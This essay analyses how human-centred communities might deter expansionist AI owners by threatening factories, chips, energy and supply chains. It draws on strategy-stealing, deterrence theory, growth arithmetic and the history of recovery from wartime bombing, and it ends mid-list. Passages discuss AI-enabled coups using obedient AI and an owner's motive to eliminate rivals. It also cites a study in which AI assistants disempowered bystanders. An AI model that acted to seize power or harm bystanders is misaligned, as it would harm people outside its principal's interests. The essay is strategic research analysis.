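# Deterring expansionist AI owners by threatening factories, compute, energy and supply chains

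## Who would threaten whom, and why threaten productive capital?

Deterrence means discouraging an adversary from an act by making it look worse than holding back. Most of the theory was developed for states and nuclear weapons, but the same reasoning applies to a possible conflict between owners of advanced AI. Some owners may use their AI to protect people and the things people value, while others may want only to gain resources and power. These expansionist owners can threaten the people whom other owners want to protect. The protective owners could respond by threatening productive capital, meaning the factories, chips, data centers, power plants and transport that further growth depends on.

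In a hypothetical case, a company owns robot factories and data centers, and its sole owner reinvests all its income in more robots and computing power. A nearby town starts with equal wealth, the same machines and equally good AI, but it spends a quarter of its income on clinics, schools and time off and reinvests the rest. If capital earns 20 percent a year for both, the company grows at 20 percent and the town at 15, so after twenty years the company is about 2.3 times as rich. Its owner then demands the valley that supplies the town's water and tells the town that its people will be in danger if it refuses.

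The town is a human-centered principal, where a "principal" is whoever an agent acts for. The company's owner is an expansionist owner. The most extreme kind of expansionist owner is a growth maximizer, who values only growth.

### What obedience settles

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns only motive, so an aligned assistant may lack skill, or may buy apples because it wrongly thinks the operator prefers them to oranges. The definition also does not depend on whether the operator's aims are good, so an AI that helps the owner take the valley can be as well aligned as one that helps the town keep it.

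Real AI systems may not obey their owners in everything. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive agent, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. The paper describes building an agent that accepts legitimate correction and still refuses misuse as an unsolved problem. If every AI obeys its owner, none will refuse to threaten the town. People may not be in a position to refuse either. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* sketches a path to a seizure of power in which a chief executive replaces employees, who might have refused orders, with obedient AI systems.

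An AI that faithfully serves one party can also hurt another without malice. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses simulated grid worlds in which an AI assistant helps one user while a bystander shares the space. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 percent of the generated environments, depending on the conditions. The rate varied widely with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. Grid worlds are very different from economies, and the town in the example, unlike the bystander, has capable AI working for it. *Loyal Agents* (2026) models something closer to the town's position, with a principal, an agent and an opponent, and trains the agent to keep exploitable information from the opponent and to resist manipulation. It then matters whether equally loyal AI on both sides makes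 the contest even.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019), an influential paper, proposed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. "Flexible" means that the humans can decide later what to do with the influence, and "stealing" means copying. For example, if a company gets rich by building chip plants, a town's AI can build chip plants too and pay the profits into the town's account. Christiano had in mind an AI with aims of its own, but the reasoning depends on aims and resources, so it also applies to an obedient AI with an expansionist owner.

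Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control 99 percent. If the humans are divided into 99 equal groups, each as good at acquiring influence as the AI, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI, and humans as a whole should keep 99 percent.

Christiano took this argument from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* (2017). In the model, each player picks an action and receives a share of the total. The shares are nonnegative and add up to 1, and the game is symmetric, so players who swap actions also swap shares. An unknown fact about the world may also affect the result. Taylor showed that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the expected shares, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. The proof divides the large coalition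 into *k* − 1 blocks, each the size of the rival coalition, and each block chooses its actions by the same random rule as the rival. Each block then expects the same share as the rival, which leaves the rival with at most 1/*k*. Setting *k* to 100 gives the 99 percent figure.

The proof assumes that the large coalition knows the rival's policy and can copy it. Taylor conceded that real strategies depend on circumstances such as location, which makes it unclear what a copy would be. The guarantee also protects only majorities. Taylor constructed games in which any majority can take almost everything, so the theorem does not protect a town that has already fallen behind the company. Nobody in the model can destroy anything, because the shares always add up to 1.

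Christiano's essay treats the assumption as a good enough approximation to reason from, and lists eleven ways it could fail. One of them already applies to the company and the town. If an AI with 1 percent of resources spends everything on future influence while humans spend a tenth of theirs on that, the AI might end up with about 10 percent of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that a majority might recover, for example by taxing savers. That seems too optimistic for the town, because its spending recurs every year and its shortfall compounds.

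Simple aims may also make it easier to gather influence. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on the essay, groups several of the eleven failures under one cause: some goals make it easier to gather influence, partly because it is easier to build AIs and institutions for goals that are easy to check. Growth is much easier to check than whether the people of a town are living well. In the discussion beneath Christiano's essay, Wei Dai added that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that correctly understands and pursues the user's real goals. People may also not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it.

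Once players can threaten each other, the condition that matters most is that their payoffs add up to a fixed total. Wei Dai (2026) drops this condition in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, using a game between players A and B, at most one of whom can win. A values winning at 3, a win by B at 2, and ruin for both at 0. B values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60 percent chance of winning and otherwise ruins both. If A passes, B gets the same options, and if B also passes, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

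Backward induction starts with B's move. B would press, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 beats the 1.5 that B expects from passing. A therefore expects only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing. Pressing would bring A 1.8 and surrender brings 2, so A surrenders. Both players have the same button with the same odds, but A would rather see B win than run a large risk of ruin, and B has no such preference for A to exploit.

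Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt told Wei Dai that if alignment were almost fully solved, the contest would be mostly unit-sum for people who care about long-run resources, with a few notable exceptions. Wei Dai answered that the possibility of a war that destroys much of the resources is enough to make the contest not unit-sum, because the more altruistic side cannot copy a threat of mutual destruction. Greenblatt may be right about the very long run, where most of the resources lie in space, but a town deciding whether to give up its water faces a contest in which much could be destroyed.

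### Human fragility and its reverse

The fourth failure on Christiano's list, "human fragility", describes the town's predicament. An AI aligned with humans may have to keep them alive, both because people want to live and because it may need living people to work out what to do with the resources it gathers. An AI that cares only about paperclips, the stock example of an aim unrelated to humans, has neither reason. It can gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems people rely on. The human-aligned AI gains nothing by making the same threat in return, because the paperclip AI does not mind losing people.

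There are some defenses against such threats. Christiano mentions storing humans to revive them later, but expects most people to be very unhappy with a world where that became necessary. Greenblatt, in the exchange with Wei Dai, mentions sheltering in a sealed bunker with little exposure to outside ideas. A town that did either would give up much of the life it meant to defend. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Convergence and Compromise* that people with the right moral views may be less inclined to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no threat were ever carried out.

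Directly after the plague example, Christiano adds in parentheses that humans could have the advantage instead. Machines that carry someone's values need "complex infrastructure" to keep running, and this dependence could be a larger or smaller liability than the human need for living ecosystems. The essay does not develop this point. The machines' dependence may be the larger liability, since people lived for millennia without chip factories and a data center cannot run without electricity. In that case, the town could deter the company by threatening its infrastructure, even if the owner cares about nobody.

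The remark needs some care here, because an expansionist owner is a person or an organization of people and may have ordinary human vulnerabilities too. The town also runs on machines and could suffer if both sides began wrecking them. But any expansionist owner needs productive capital to keep growing, so a threat against that capital is the one most likely to deter an owner who cares about little besides growth.

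### Punishment, denial and the choice of target

Whether such a threat would deter an owner depends on how the owner weighs the alternatives. According to Schaub (2009), the target of deterrence compares the expected value of compliance with that of defiance. The deterrer has to make defiance worth less than compliance by reducing its benefits (deterrence by denial) or increasing the harm the target would suffer for it (deterrence by punishment). In a military context, RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran* treats the ability to reinforce quickly as a signal of denial and the positioning of additional strike forces as a signal of punishment.

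Let *p* be the owner's chance of taking the valley, *G* the gain from it, *q* the chance that the town retaliates, and *L* the loss from retaliation as the owner values it. An attack is worth *pG* − *qL*. If leaving the town alone is worth zero, punishment deters when *qL* exceeds *pG*. With a gain of 100, a 60 percent chance of success and a threatened loss of 200, the owner holds back only if the chance of retaliation is above 30 percent. Denial deters by lowering *p*. Defenses that cut the chance of success to 10 percent reduce the expected gain from 60 to 10, so an attack that costs more than 10 to mount is no longer worthwhile even if the town never retaliates.

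Denial also helps if deterrence fails. *Beyond deterrence* observes that the power to deny an opponent its military objectives influences the opponent's calculations beforehand and also helps to stave off an attack. Punishment offers no such protection once an attack is under way. In *Deterrence and Defense*, Snyder (1961) set out to combine deterrence and defense in a single theory because strategists had long treated them separately. The town would presumably want both, and would still need vaccines, shelters and guards on the reservoir even if it threatened factories.

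Denial and punishment usually have different targets, which Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, labels "guns" and "butter". Denial disrupts the aggressor's military forces, while punishment damages what its civilians value. Nuclear strategists call attacks on forces "counterforce" and attacks on cities and industry "countervalue". Threatening wealth appeals to the side with fewer weapons. The introduction to the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) describes a theory then growing in popularity, "minimum deterrence", according to which a country able to devastate the Soviet Union with 500 hydrogen bombs need not worry much that the Soviets could reply with 5,000. The introduction harshly criticizes the theory and attributes its popularity partly to its being a facile way to keep defense spending low. Still, a town that cannot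 field as many robots as the company has reason to take the idea seriously.

Productive capital can be both wealth and a source of armed force. Destroying a robot factory, for example, punishes its owner at once and may weaken the owner's forces later. Productive capital could also replace cities as the hostage. Governments in the Cold War minded losing their cities, but a growth maximizer has no population that it would mind losing in that way.

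A deterrent of this kind needs capability, credibility and a target who minds the loss. Capability means that the town can reach and disable enough of the company's capital, even after the company has struck. Credibility is the owner's estimate of *q*, and it is hard to secure. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a case in which Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and threatens to do so unless Bob pays her $1,000. If Bob refuses, pressing the button gains Alice nothing and costs her $500, so Bob may reasonably doubt that she would. The owner could similarly doubt that the town would retaliate after losing its valley. The town would also have to convince the owner that restraint will keep the factories safe, since an owner who expects to lose them either way has no reason to hold back.

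The last requirement concerns *L*, the owner's loss from retaliation, which depends on the owner's aims rather than the price of what is destroyed. In the example above, the expected gain is 60, so a loss of 200 deters the owner if the probability of retaliation is above 30 percent. If the owner could rebuild so fast that the same damage meant a loss of only 50, even certain retaliation would not deter the owner.

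## What does a growth maximizer lose when its capital is destroyed?

How much a growth maximizer loses when its capital is destroyed depends on what it is trying to maximize, since "growth" could mean growing quickly, ending up with as much as possible, or having more than anyone else. It cares about nobody and can replace factories and data centers, and if it is patient enough, it may not mind spending a few years rebuilding. In that case *L*, the owner's loss from retaliation, would be close to zero, and the town could not deter the company however many factories it could reach.

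### Locust-like values

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described "locust-like" value systems, which aim only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximizer also gathers resources, but it wants them for something, which gives it a reason to avoid waste. Suppose burning a galaxy would get a colonizing fleet to the next galaxy 1 percent faster. The paperclip maximizer would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips, and it could agree with its rivals not to burn galaxies. A locust-like agent has no interest in such an agreement, because it wants to burn the galaxy. Carlsmith expects it to welcome arms races for the same reason.

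This makes a locust-like owner hard to bargain with, but deterring it requires less common ground than agreeing with it to avoid waste. The owner only has to prefer keeping its factories to losing them. The point about arms races also seems too strong for an owner that wants to grow, since steel and chips used in weapons cannot be used in new factories.

Carlsmith came to regret the word "locust", which makes the holders of these values sound like pests, and suggested "power maximizer" instead. He also admitted that his choice of opponent is slightly unfair. To show that good values can be at a disadvantage, he could pick whichever possible value system would beat them, and locust-like values are an odd extreme.

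The pure growth maximizer may still matter, because competition could favor it. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an uncoordinated spread through space in which agents that use resources only to copy themselves and claim more territory gradually displace agents with other goals. This selection would take a long time, and the company's owner is a person who probably has mixed motives. Motives other than growth would usually give the owner more to lose, so a threat that works on a pure growth maximizer should also work on most real owners.

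### Loss as delay

The simplest way to measure the damage is in time. Suppose an owner's capital doubles at regular intervals, and an attack destroys a fraction *f* of it, spread evenly across every industry. The surviving fraction, 1 − *f*, keeps doubling at the old pace. It regains its former size after *n* doublings, where (1 − *f*) × 2ⁿ = 1, which gives *n* = log₂(1/(1 − *f*)). Losing half the capital sets the owner back one doubling time, losing 90 percent about 3.3, and losing 99 percent about 6.6. Destroying the last 9 percent of the original capital in that range adds as much delay as destroying the first 90 percent.

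How long this takes in years depends on how fast the economy grows. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates the growth rate of an economy in which AI and robots do all the work. Using 2017 US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, he calculated the fastest those industries could grow if their output went into building more capacity. He estimates that physical output would double roughly once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Robot production currently grows more slowly, doubling about every three years on average according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

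As an illustration, evenly spread damage would cost an owner the following amounts of time:

| Capital destroyed | Doublings lost | If capital doubles every year | If it doubles every 20 months | If it doubles every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1 | 1 year | 1.7 years | 3 years |
| Three quarters | 2 | 2 years | 3.3 years | 6 years |
| Nine tenths | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 5.5 years | 10 years |
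| 99 percent | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 11 years | 20 years |

Faster growth shortens the delay. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) calculate that a robot could pay for itself in less than six months, so the robot population might double within months even if only robots' earnings funded new robots. They also consider machines that reproduce as fast as living things. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass in less than 48 hours. An industry growing at that pace would recover in about a week after losing nine tenths of its capital.

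Growth would be slower at the start. Binder expects total production to take several years to double after AI can do the work humans do, because the economy begins with few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. If the owner measures its losses in time, a threat to productive capital is therefore most effective in these early years.

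The formula assumes that an attack damages the means of production along with everything else. AI chips show why this matters. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. Suppose an owner has its own chip plants, and its total computing power doubles at the same pace. Halving both its data centers and its chip plants would set it back nine months. If an attack halved only the data centers, chip production would not slow, and the owner would regain its old total in a little over five months. Even if it lost every data center but kept its plants, it would need only nine months.

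The lasting effects differ even more. If the chip plants survive, the shortfall stays the same size while the total keeps growing, so it soon becomes a negligible share of the total. An owner who loses half of everything stays nine months behind its original path indefinitely. This comparison assumes that the plants can run without the data centers, which may be false if the AI in the data centers operates them. If the plants can run on their own, an owner who cares about delay has the most reason to fear losing the factories that build other factories.

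### How much does a year matter?

Delays of this length hardly matter to an owner who only wants as many resources as possible in the end. Most of the resources it could ever reach are in other galaxies, which the expansion of the universe is gradually carrying out of reach. The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, or a few galaxies out of some 20 billion. Waiting a million years would lose only about 0.02 percent. An owner who wanted to collect as much starlight as possible would lose slightly more, because stars burn while it waits, but still only about one part in 4 billion a year.

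If an owner wants the largest final total and its capital doubles every year, losing nine tenths of that capital reduces the final total by about one part in 1.5 billion. This case best supports the claim that a growth maximizer has little to lose.

The loss is much larger if the owner is impatient. An owner that discounts the future at 5 percent a year divides the value of anything by 1.05 for each year it has to wait. Reaching every later goal 3.3 years late then costs it about 15 percent of the value of those goals. At a discount rate of 50 percent, the loss is about 74 percent. Most expansionist owners would probably discount the future at a noticeable rate, because human owners grow old and investors want returns within their lifetimes. A locust-like agent in Carlsmith's sense would also mind the delay, since it wants to grow as fast as possible. An owner that wants to accumulate as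 much as it can, and does not care when, would be indifferent to losing a few years.

### Loss as share

Even a patient owner may care about delay if others keep growing in the meantime. Suppose the owner has 60 units of capital, humans have 40, and both grow at the same rate. Destroying half of the owner's capital leaves it with 30 units, so its share of the total falls from 60 percent to 43 percent. The share stays there permanently because equal growth multiplies both sides by the same factor. If both grew faster, the owner would get back to 60 units sooner, but humans would have 80 by then.

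If both sides lose half their capital, the owner has 30 units and the humans have 20, so the owner's share is still 60 percent. Destruction that takes the same fraction from everyone leaves every share unchanged. An owner who cares only about its share therefore has no reason to fear such destruction, even if it destroys 99 percent of the world's capital. For that owner, the contest is again unit-sum, as in Taylor's model, because shares always add up to 1. It isn't unit-sum for the humans, because they also lose the clinics, homes and food supplies that their capital supported.

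This weakens retaliation in kind as a deterrent. Suppose the owner attacks first and halves the humans' capital, which raises its own share to 75 percent (60 units against 20). If the humans then halve the owner's capital, the shares return to 60 and 40 percent. Retaliation cancels the owner's gain but leaves its share no lower than before the attack. If the owner sees any chance that the humans will not retaliate, attacking still looks worthwhile.

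To deter this owner, the humans must be able to destroy a larger fraction of its capital than they lose of their own. If they could destroy three quarters of the owner's capital after its first strike, retaliation would cut its share to 43 percent (15 units against 20). The owner would then expect to lose share by attacking if it thought the chance of retaliation was above about 47 percent.

### Third parties

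The result changes if a third party stays out of the fight. Suppose the owner has 50 units of capital, the humans have 30 and the third party has 20. If the owner and the humans each lose half, the owner has 25 units left, the humans have 15 and the third party still has 20. The owner's share of the total falls from 50 percent to 41.7 percent and the humans' share falls from 30 percent to 25 percent, while the third party's share rises from 20 percent to 33.3 percent. If the owner and the humans destroy nine tenths of each other's capital, the third party's share rises to 71 percent.

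More generally, if a third party starts with a share *z* and the two sides halve each other's capital, each side keeps 1/(1 + *z*) of its former share. Each loses a sixth of its share if *z* is 20 percent and a third if *z* is 50 percent. Mutual destruction is therefore a better deterrent when the owner has strong rivals outside the fight.

Such rivals seem likely to exist. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top AI laboratories, so a war between two of those laboratories would leave much of it with other owners. Owners also seem likely to care how they compare with their rivals. Binder thinks that countries and companies with automated industries would reinvest most of their output to stay competitive with one another, which makes sense only if relative position matters to them.

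However, a strong third party has drawbacks as well as benefits for the humans. They lose the same proportion of their share as the owner does. The third party, which may be another expansionist owner, would also have an interest in provoking the fight. The original owner could preserve its share by attacking the third party's capital too, which would spread the damage to people who had threatened nobody.

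Rivals also increase what an owner could lose through delay in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse list races to grab resources beyond Earth among the challenges that an AI-driven acceleration of technology would bring. If the first to reach a galaxy can hold it, an owner whose ships leave a year after a rival's, at the same speed, could find every galaxy taken. The loss depends heavily on how close the rival is. If the only competitors were alien civilizations about a billion light-years apart, an owner that delayed by a year would lose at most about one part in 300 million of what it could otherwise claim.

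### When the owner grows faster

The owner's loss of share is permanent if both sides grow at the same rate, but an expansionist owner would probably grow faster than the humans. Suppose the owner has 60 units of capital, which double every year, and the humans have 40, which double every two years. An attack that halves only the owner's capital leaves the owner with 30 units. Two years later the owner has 120 and the humans have 80, which restores the original ratio of 60 to 40.

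The owner is still behind, since without the attack it would have had 240 units against 80, or 75 percent. But because it grows faster than everyone else, its share approaches 100 percent either way, and the attack only makes it reach each level two years later.

The time needed to restore the old ratio is the number of doublings lost divided by the difference between the two growth rates, in doublings per year. In Binder's figures, an economy that reinvests everything doubles once a year, while one that reinvests half doubles 0.6 times a year. The faster economy would need two and a half years to make up for losing half its capital, and a little over eight to make up for losing nine tenths. In the example of the company and the town, which grow at 20 and 15 percent a year, the company would need about 16 years to restore the old ratio after losing half its capital. Such a slow recovery could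 matter a great deal to a human owner.

Computing power is a real case of unequal growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If those rates continued, a company growing like OpenAI that lost half its computing power could regain its old share of the world total in about two years and five months. But OpenAI pays for its growth with revenue and investors' money, and a company that had just lost half its data centers might find both harder to get.

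A temporary loss can still be dangerous. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production, and production can be turned into weapons. An owner that falls two doublings behind an otherwise equal rival has a quarter of the rival's industrial capacity until it catches up. If the rival attacks during that time, the owner may never catch up.

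### Total loss and surviving copies

As *f* approaches 1, the delay grows without limit, but slowly. If only a millionth of the owner's capital survives, full recovery takes about 20 doublings, or 20 years if capital doubles every year. This assumes that the surviving millionth includes a working sample of every industry the owner needs. An owner left with no chip plants, for example, would have to rebuild them before its capital could grow at the old rate. The loss could also be permanent if rivals took over the sites and materials the owner needed to rebuild.

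A patient owner has most reason to fear total loss. If a year's delay loses it one part in 5 billion of everything it could ever have, it should accept that delay to cut its chance of losing everything by one in 5 billion. A one-in-a-million chance of total loss is then as bad as a delay of 5,000 years. An owner that would barely mind losing nine tenths of its factories should therefore still be very cautious about any conflict that could destroy it completely. It would also have a strong motive to get rid of anyone able to do so.

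Software makes total loss harder to inflict. Assadi observes that AI systems have no natural lifespan, that owners may be able to copy them like other programs, and that a system whose goals have drifted could be reset to an earlier state. An owner who keeps copies of its AI and factory designs in several places does not lose them when a data center burns. It can rebuild without repeating the research, and the restored AI will still pursue the same aims. The rebuilt facilities may be better than the originals, since the owner can use its latest designs.

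But stored copies are useless if the owner has no working computers to run them on and nobody will sell or lend it any. With a few robots, a power supply and access to materials, the same copies could direct a recovery that takes years rather than generations. So when the software survives, many losses that look total are only delays, which matter least to patient owners. To threaten such an owner with total loss, humans would have to be able to both destroy what it has and prevent it from rebuilding.

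### Comparing the loss with the prize

A small loss can still deter if the prize is smaller. Suppose the company's owner is perfectly patient and has no rivals to fear, and taking the valley would add 1 percent to its capital. If capital doubles every year, that would put the owner about five days ahead. Retaliation that destroyed half its capital would put it a year behind, which is trivial on a cosmic scale but still far more than five days. With a 60 percent chance of taking the valley, the expected gain is about three days, so a chance of retaliation just under 1 percent is enough to make the attack a bad bet.

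The comparison changes when the owner wants to eliminate the humans as competitors for good. Suppose again that the owner has 60 percent of all capital and grows at the same rate as the humans. If it tries to eliminate them, it has a 60 percent chance of taking everything and otherwise keeps its current share, so without retaliation its expected share is 84 percent. This is a permanent gain of 24 percentage points, while a delay of 3.3 years would lose it only one part in 1.5 billion of everything it will ever own. Threatening to destroy nine tenths of the owner's capital would therefore not deter it if it expected to rebuild before anyone could take advantage.

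Retaliation that left the owner with nothing could deter it, but only if the chance of total loss exceeded about 29 percent. If that chance is *q*, the owner's expected share is 84 × (1 − *q*) percent, which falls below the 60 percent it already has once *q* passes that threshold. The humans would need at least that chance of destroying the owner's capital beyond recovery, even after an attack meant to destroy their ability to respond.

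## How quickly is destroyed capital rebuilt?

In the delay formula, whatever survives an attack keeps growing at its old pace. Economies have often grown faster than that after a war, with output returning to its earlier trend within a generation. Growth has fallen below the old pace when an attacker kept destroying something that every other industry needed. An AI economy could grow faster or slower than before, depending on what survives and how long the missing parts take to replace.

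### German industry under bombing

The best evidence on repair during a war comes from Germany. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) inspected several hundred German plants, cities and areas, seized production records and questioned thousands of people, including nearly all the surviving leaders.

American bombers attacked Schweinfurt in August 1943 because war production needed ball bearings and plants around the town made about half of Germany's. By September, the town's output was down to 35 percent of its earlier level. A second raid in October again did severe damage, but the attackers lost 62 of 228 bombers and stayed away for four months. The Germans used the time to spread production across more sites, draw on stocks and redesign equipment to use other bearings. The raids had also damaged machine tools much less than the buildings around them. Output was back to its old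 level by the autumn of 1944, and the US Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production.

The attacks on synthetic oil plants, which made fuel from coal, had a very different result. Output fell from 316,000 tons a month before the attacks began in May 1944 to 17,000 tons in September. Repairs were just as energetic as at Schweinfurt, with up to 350,000 people working on them. Leuna, the largest plant, was partly running again about ten days after the first raid. But bombers attacked it 22 times in all, dropping more bombs on it than on the whole ball-bearing industry, and it averaged 9 percent of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war.

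Oil plants were also harder to disperse than bearing factories, and other industries depended on them. The oil plants supplied most of Germany's synthetic nitrogen, which went into explosives and fertilizer, and the largest synthetic rubber plant stopped when it lost its hydrogen from the Leuna plant. The Survey, however, called the attack on transport the decisive blow to the economy. Railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars a week in August 1944 but only 214,000 in early March 1945, and by then coal could hardly leave the Ruhr.

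It concluded that no indispensable industry went out of action permanently after a single attack. If the town in the running example retaliated once, the company's production would probably fall sharply and then recover, as it did at Schweinfurt. Keeping the factories shut would require striking them repeatedly, which the Allies could do only because they controlled the air. A town that has just absorbed a first strike is unlikely to be in that position.

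Germany had the advantage of spare capacity, since much of its industry worked a single shift until late in the war and it had plenty of spare machinery. An owner who maximizes growth by running every machine and reinvesting everything would have much less.

### Recovery after the war

Bombed cities can regain their former relative size and industries once the bombing stops. In Japan, Allied bombing destroyed almost half the structures in 66 cities. The economists Davis and Weinstein used data on about 300 Japanese cities, most of them barely damaged, to test whether the bombing changed their relative size. They isolated the part of each city's wartime population change that deaths and destroyed buildings could explain, then compared it with the city's later growth. The typical bombed city regained its former share of the population within about 15 years, or 20 after allowing for prewar growth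 trends. Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their earlier growth trends. In later work on 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that a city typically recovered the same industries it had before.

Recovery inside Hiroshima was faster still. The bomb destroyed the center and spared the outskirts, but *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* finds that the prewar pattern of activity across the city had returned within five years.

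Vietnam is a harder test, because it was very poor and took at least three times the tonnage of bombs dropped in the Second World War. *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) compared 584 districts, a tenth of which took about 70 percent of the bombs and other munitions. Planners might have chosen districts that were already richer or poorer, so the study used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the wartime border, to isolate differences in bombing unrelated to local prospects. It found no lasting harmful effects by 2002 on poverty rates, consumption, electricity infrastructure, literacy or population density. Heavily bombed districts consumed somewhat less in the early 1990s but then grew faster, and extra state investment seems to have helped.

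These studies compare places within one country, so they cannot show how the war affected the country's economy as a whole. Miguel and Roland note that income per person in 2005 was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand, though the two countries differed in many other ways. They also cite Organski and Kugler, who found that the effects of the two world wars on national economies faded after 15 to 20 years, in both capitalist and socialist countries. Both winners and losers returned to their prewar trends, a pattern known as the "phoenix factor".

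Economies do not always recover from wartime destruction. *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (2013) examines the most severe wars since 1920 and finds that every country made up its population losses but that economic results differed, with the most developed countries recovering from immense destruction. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports that bombed cities in West Germany recovered much as Japan's did, while those in East Germany followed a different path. JPRI's *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) links the legacy of American bombing in Laos to slower growth and continuing poverty.

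An owner with good technology and intact organization resembles West Germany more than Laos. But a recovery of 15 to 20 years is slow if rivals' economies are doubling every year or two, so the strength of the deterrent depends mainly on whether an AI economy would recover faster than these countries did.

### Why output catches up

Bombing destroys a city's buildings more easily than its ability to produce. The economist Jack Hirshleifer, in an encyclopedia entry for Econlib, describes the 1943 firebombing of Hamburg, which destroyed about half the city's buildings and killed some 40,000 people, under 3 percent of those at risk. Main-line trains were running within days, the central bank reopened on the seventh day, and within a few months the city had regained 80 percent of its former productivity.

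The standard growth model explains why a place that has lost capital but kept its workers and technology attracts investment. In the model, output is *Y* = *AK*^α *L*^(1−α), where *K* is capital, *L* is labor, *A* is the level of technology and α is commonly set at about one third. If half the capital disappears and everything else survives, output falls by about 21 percent. Each remaining unit of capital has twice as many workers to run it, so the return on a new machine rises by about 59 percent. Because output falls by less than capital, saving the same share of income makes the capital stock grow unusually fast until it returns to its old path.

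The model underestimates the loss of output in the first months because it assumes that surviving machines can move at once to wherever they are most useful. A surviving bakery cannot replace a ruined power station. If the lost machines were of average productivity and nothing can replace them, losing 3 percent of capital reduces output by 3 percent, rather than the 1 percent that the model predicts.

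Recovery also depends on institutions surviving. Hirshleifer's counterexample is Russia, where industrial production fell to 20 percent of its prewar level during the civil war. The economy got worse after the Bolsheviks won, because they set about abolishing markets and money. It began to recover almost as soon as they allowed private trade again in 1921.

A fully automated company would have some protection against this kind of collapse. Obedient AI systems do not need wages or secure homes to work, and the owner can move robots between sites without a price system. The company would still need money and contracts to buy whatever it does not make itself.

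The larger difference is that Hamburg still had its workers after its buildings were destroyed. In an economy where AI and robots do all the work, the workers are capital too, and the same attack can destroy both. In the model, α then rises toward 1. An owner who loses half of everything keeps half the output, and the return on new machines stays the same, so there is no period of faster catch-up growth, which is also what the delay formula assumes. The historical record may therefore make recovery from an evenly spread attack look easier than it would be.

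When damage is uneven, the capital that survives makes it more valuable to replace what was lost. If the company loses its robots but keeps its robot factories, power supply and AI, each new robot is extremely valuable, and the owner will put all its resources into making more. Stored copies of the AI and its designs preserve the know-how needed to rebuild, as surviving engineers did in Germany. The speed of recovery then depends on how quickly the company can make the missing part.

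### Could an economy fall too far to recover?

Cold War analysts argued about whether an industrial economy could be damaged too badly to recover. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, thought recovery was likely even after a nuclear war. In *How Many Can Be Saved* (1959), he called such a war an unprecedented catastrophe in some ways but still a limited one. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he gave rough economic recovery times of one year if 2 million Americans died, ten years if 20 million died and a hundred years if 160 million died. Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, expected a period of privation after an attack but found nothing in the historical record to justify pessimism about eventual recovery.

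Kahn's figures were guesses about an event with no precedent, and his smooth schedule leaves out the possibility of a threshold below which recovery fails. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes recovery as a race to restart production while survivors live off stocks and wear out their tools. If production matches what they use up before the stocks run out, the economy is viable. If not, consumption has to fall to the level of production, which probably lowers production further, and the spiral might end only at the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages. According to the study, enough equipment would probably survive, and organization would be the most serious problem. A Cato Institute analysis was more pessimistic, arguing that others had greatly understated the damage nuclear war would do to a complex industrial society.

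Evidence from bombing in the Second World War cannot settle this dispute, because the damaged cities could get help from places that were still working. West Germany and Japan could also trade with an undamaged United States. An owner who loses everything at once and has nobody willing to trade with them is closer to the case that worried the Office of Technology Assessment.

The same race can occur with machines. Suppose an attack destroys the company's only chip plant, a replacement takes five years, and a fifth of the surviving chips fail each year. When the new plant is due to open, only about a third of the surviving computing power is left. If building and running the plant takes more computing power than that, it never opens. The owner can, however, switch off most of its machines and save them for later, an option hungry people lack. A threshold probably exists for machines too, but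 a careful owner could stay above it after losses that would ruin a human society.

### The slowest part sets the pace

When production needs several inputs and none can substitute for another, the scarcest one limits output. A data center with a building, chips and cooling still can't run without a transformer. The speed of recovery therefore depends on the input that takes longest to replace.

Replacement times for the physical parts of an AI economy vary a great deal. The following are rough figures for the mid-2020s, when demand was unusually strong:

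- Data centers usually took one to three years to build. Elon Musk's company xAI got its first large cluster in Memphis running in about four months in 2024, by using an existing factory building.
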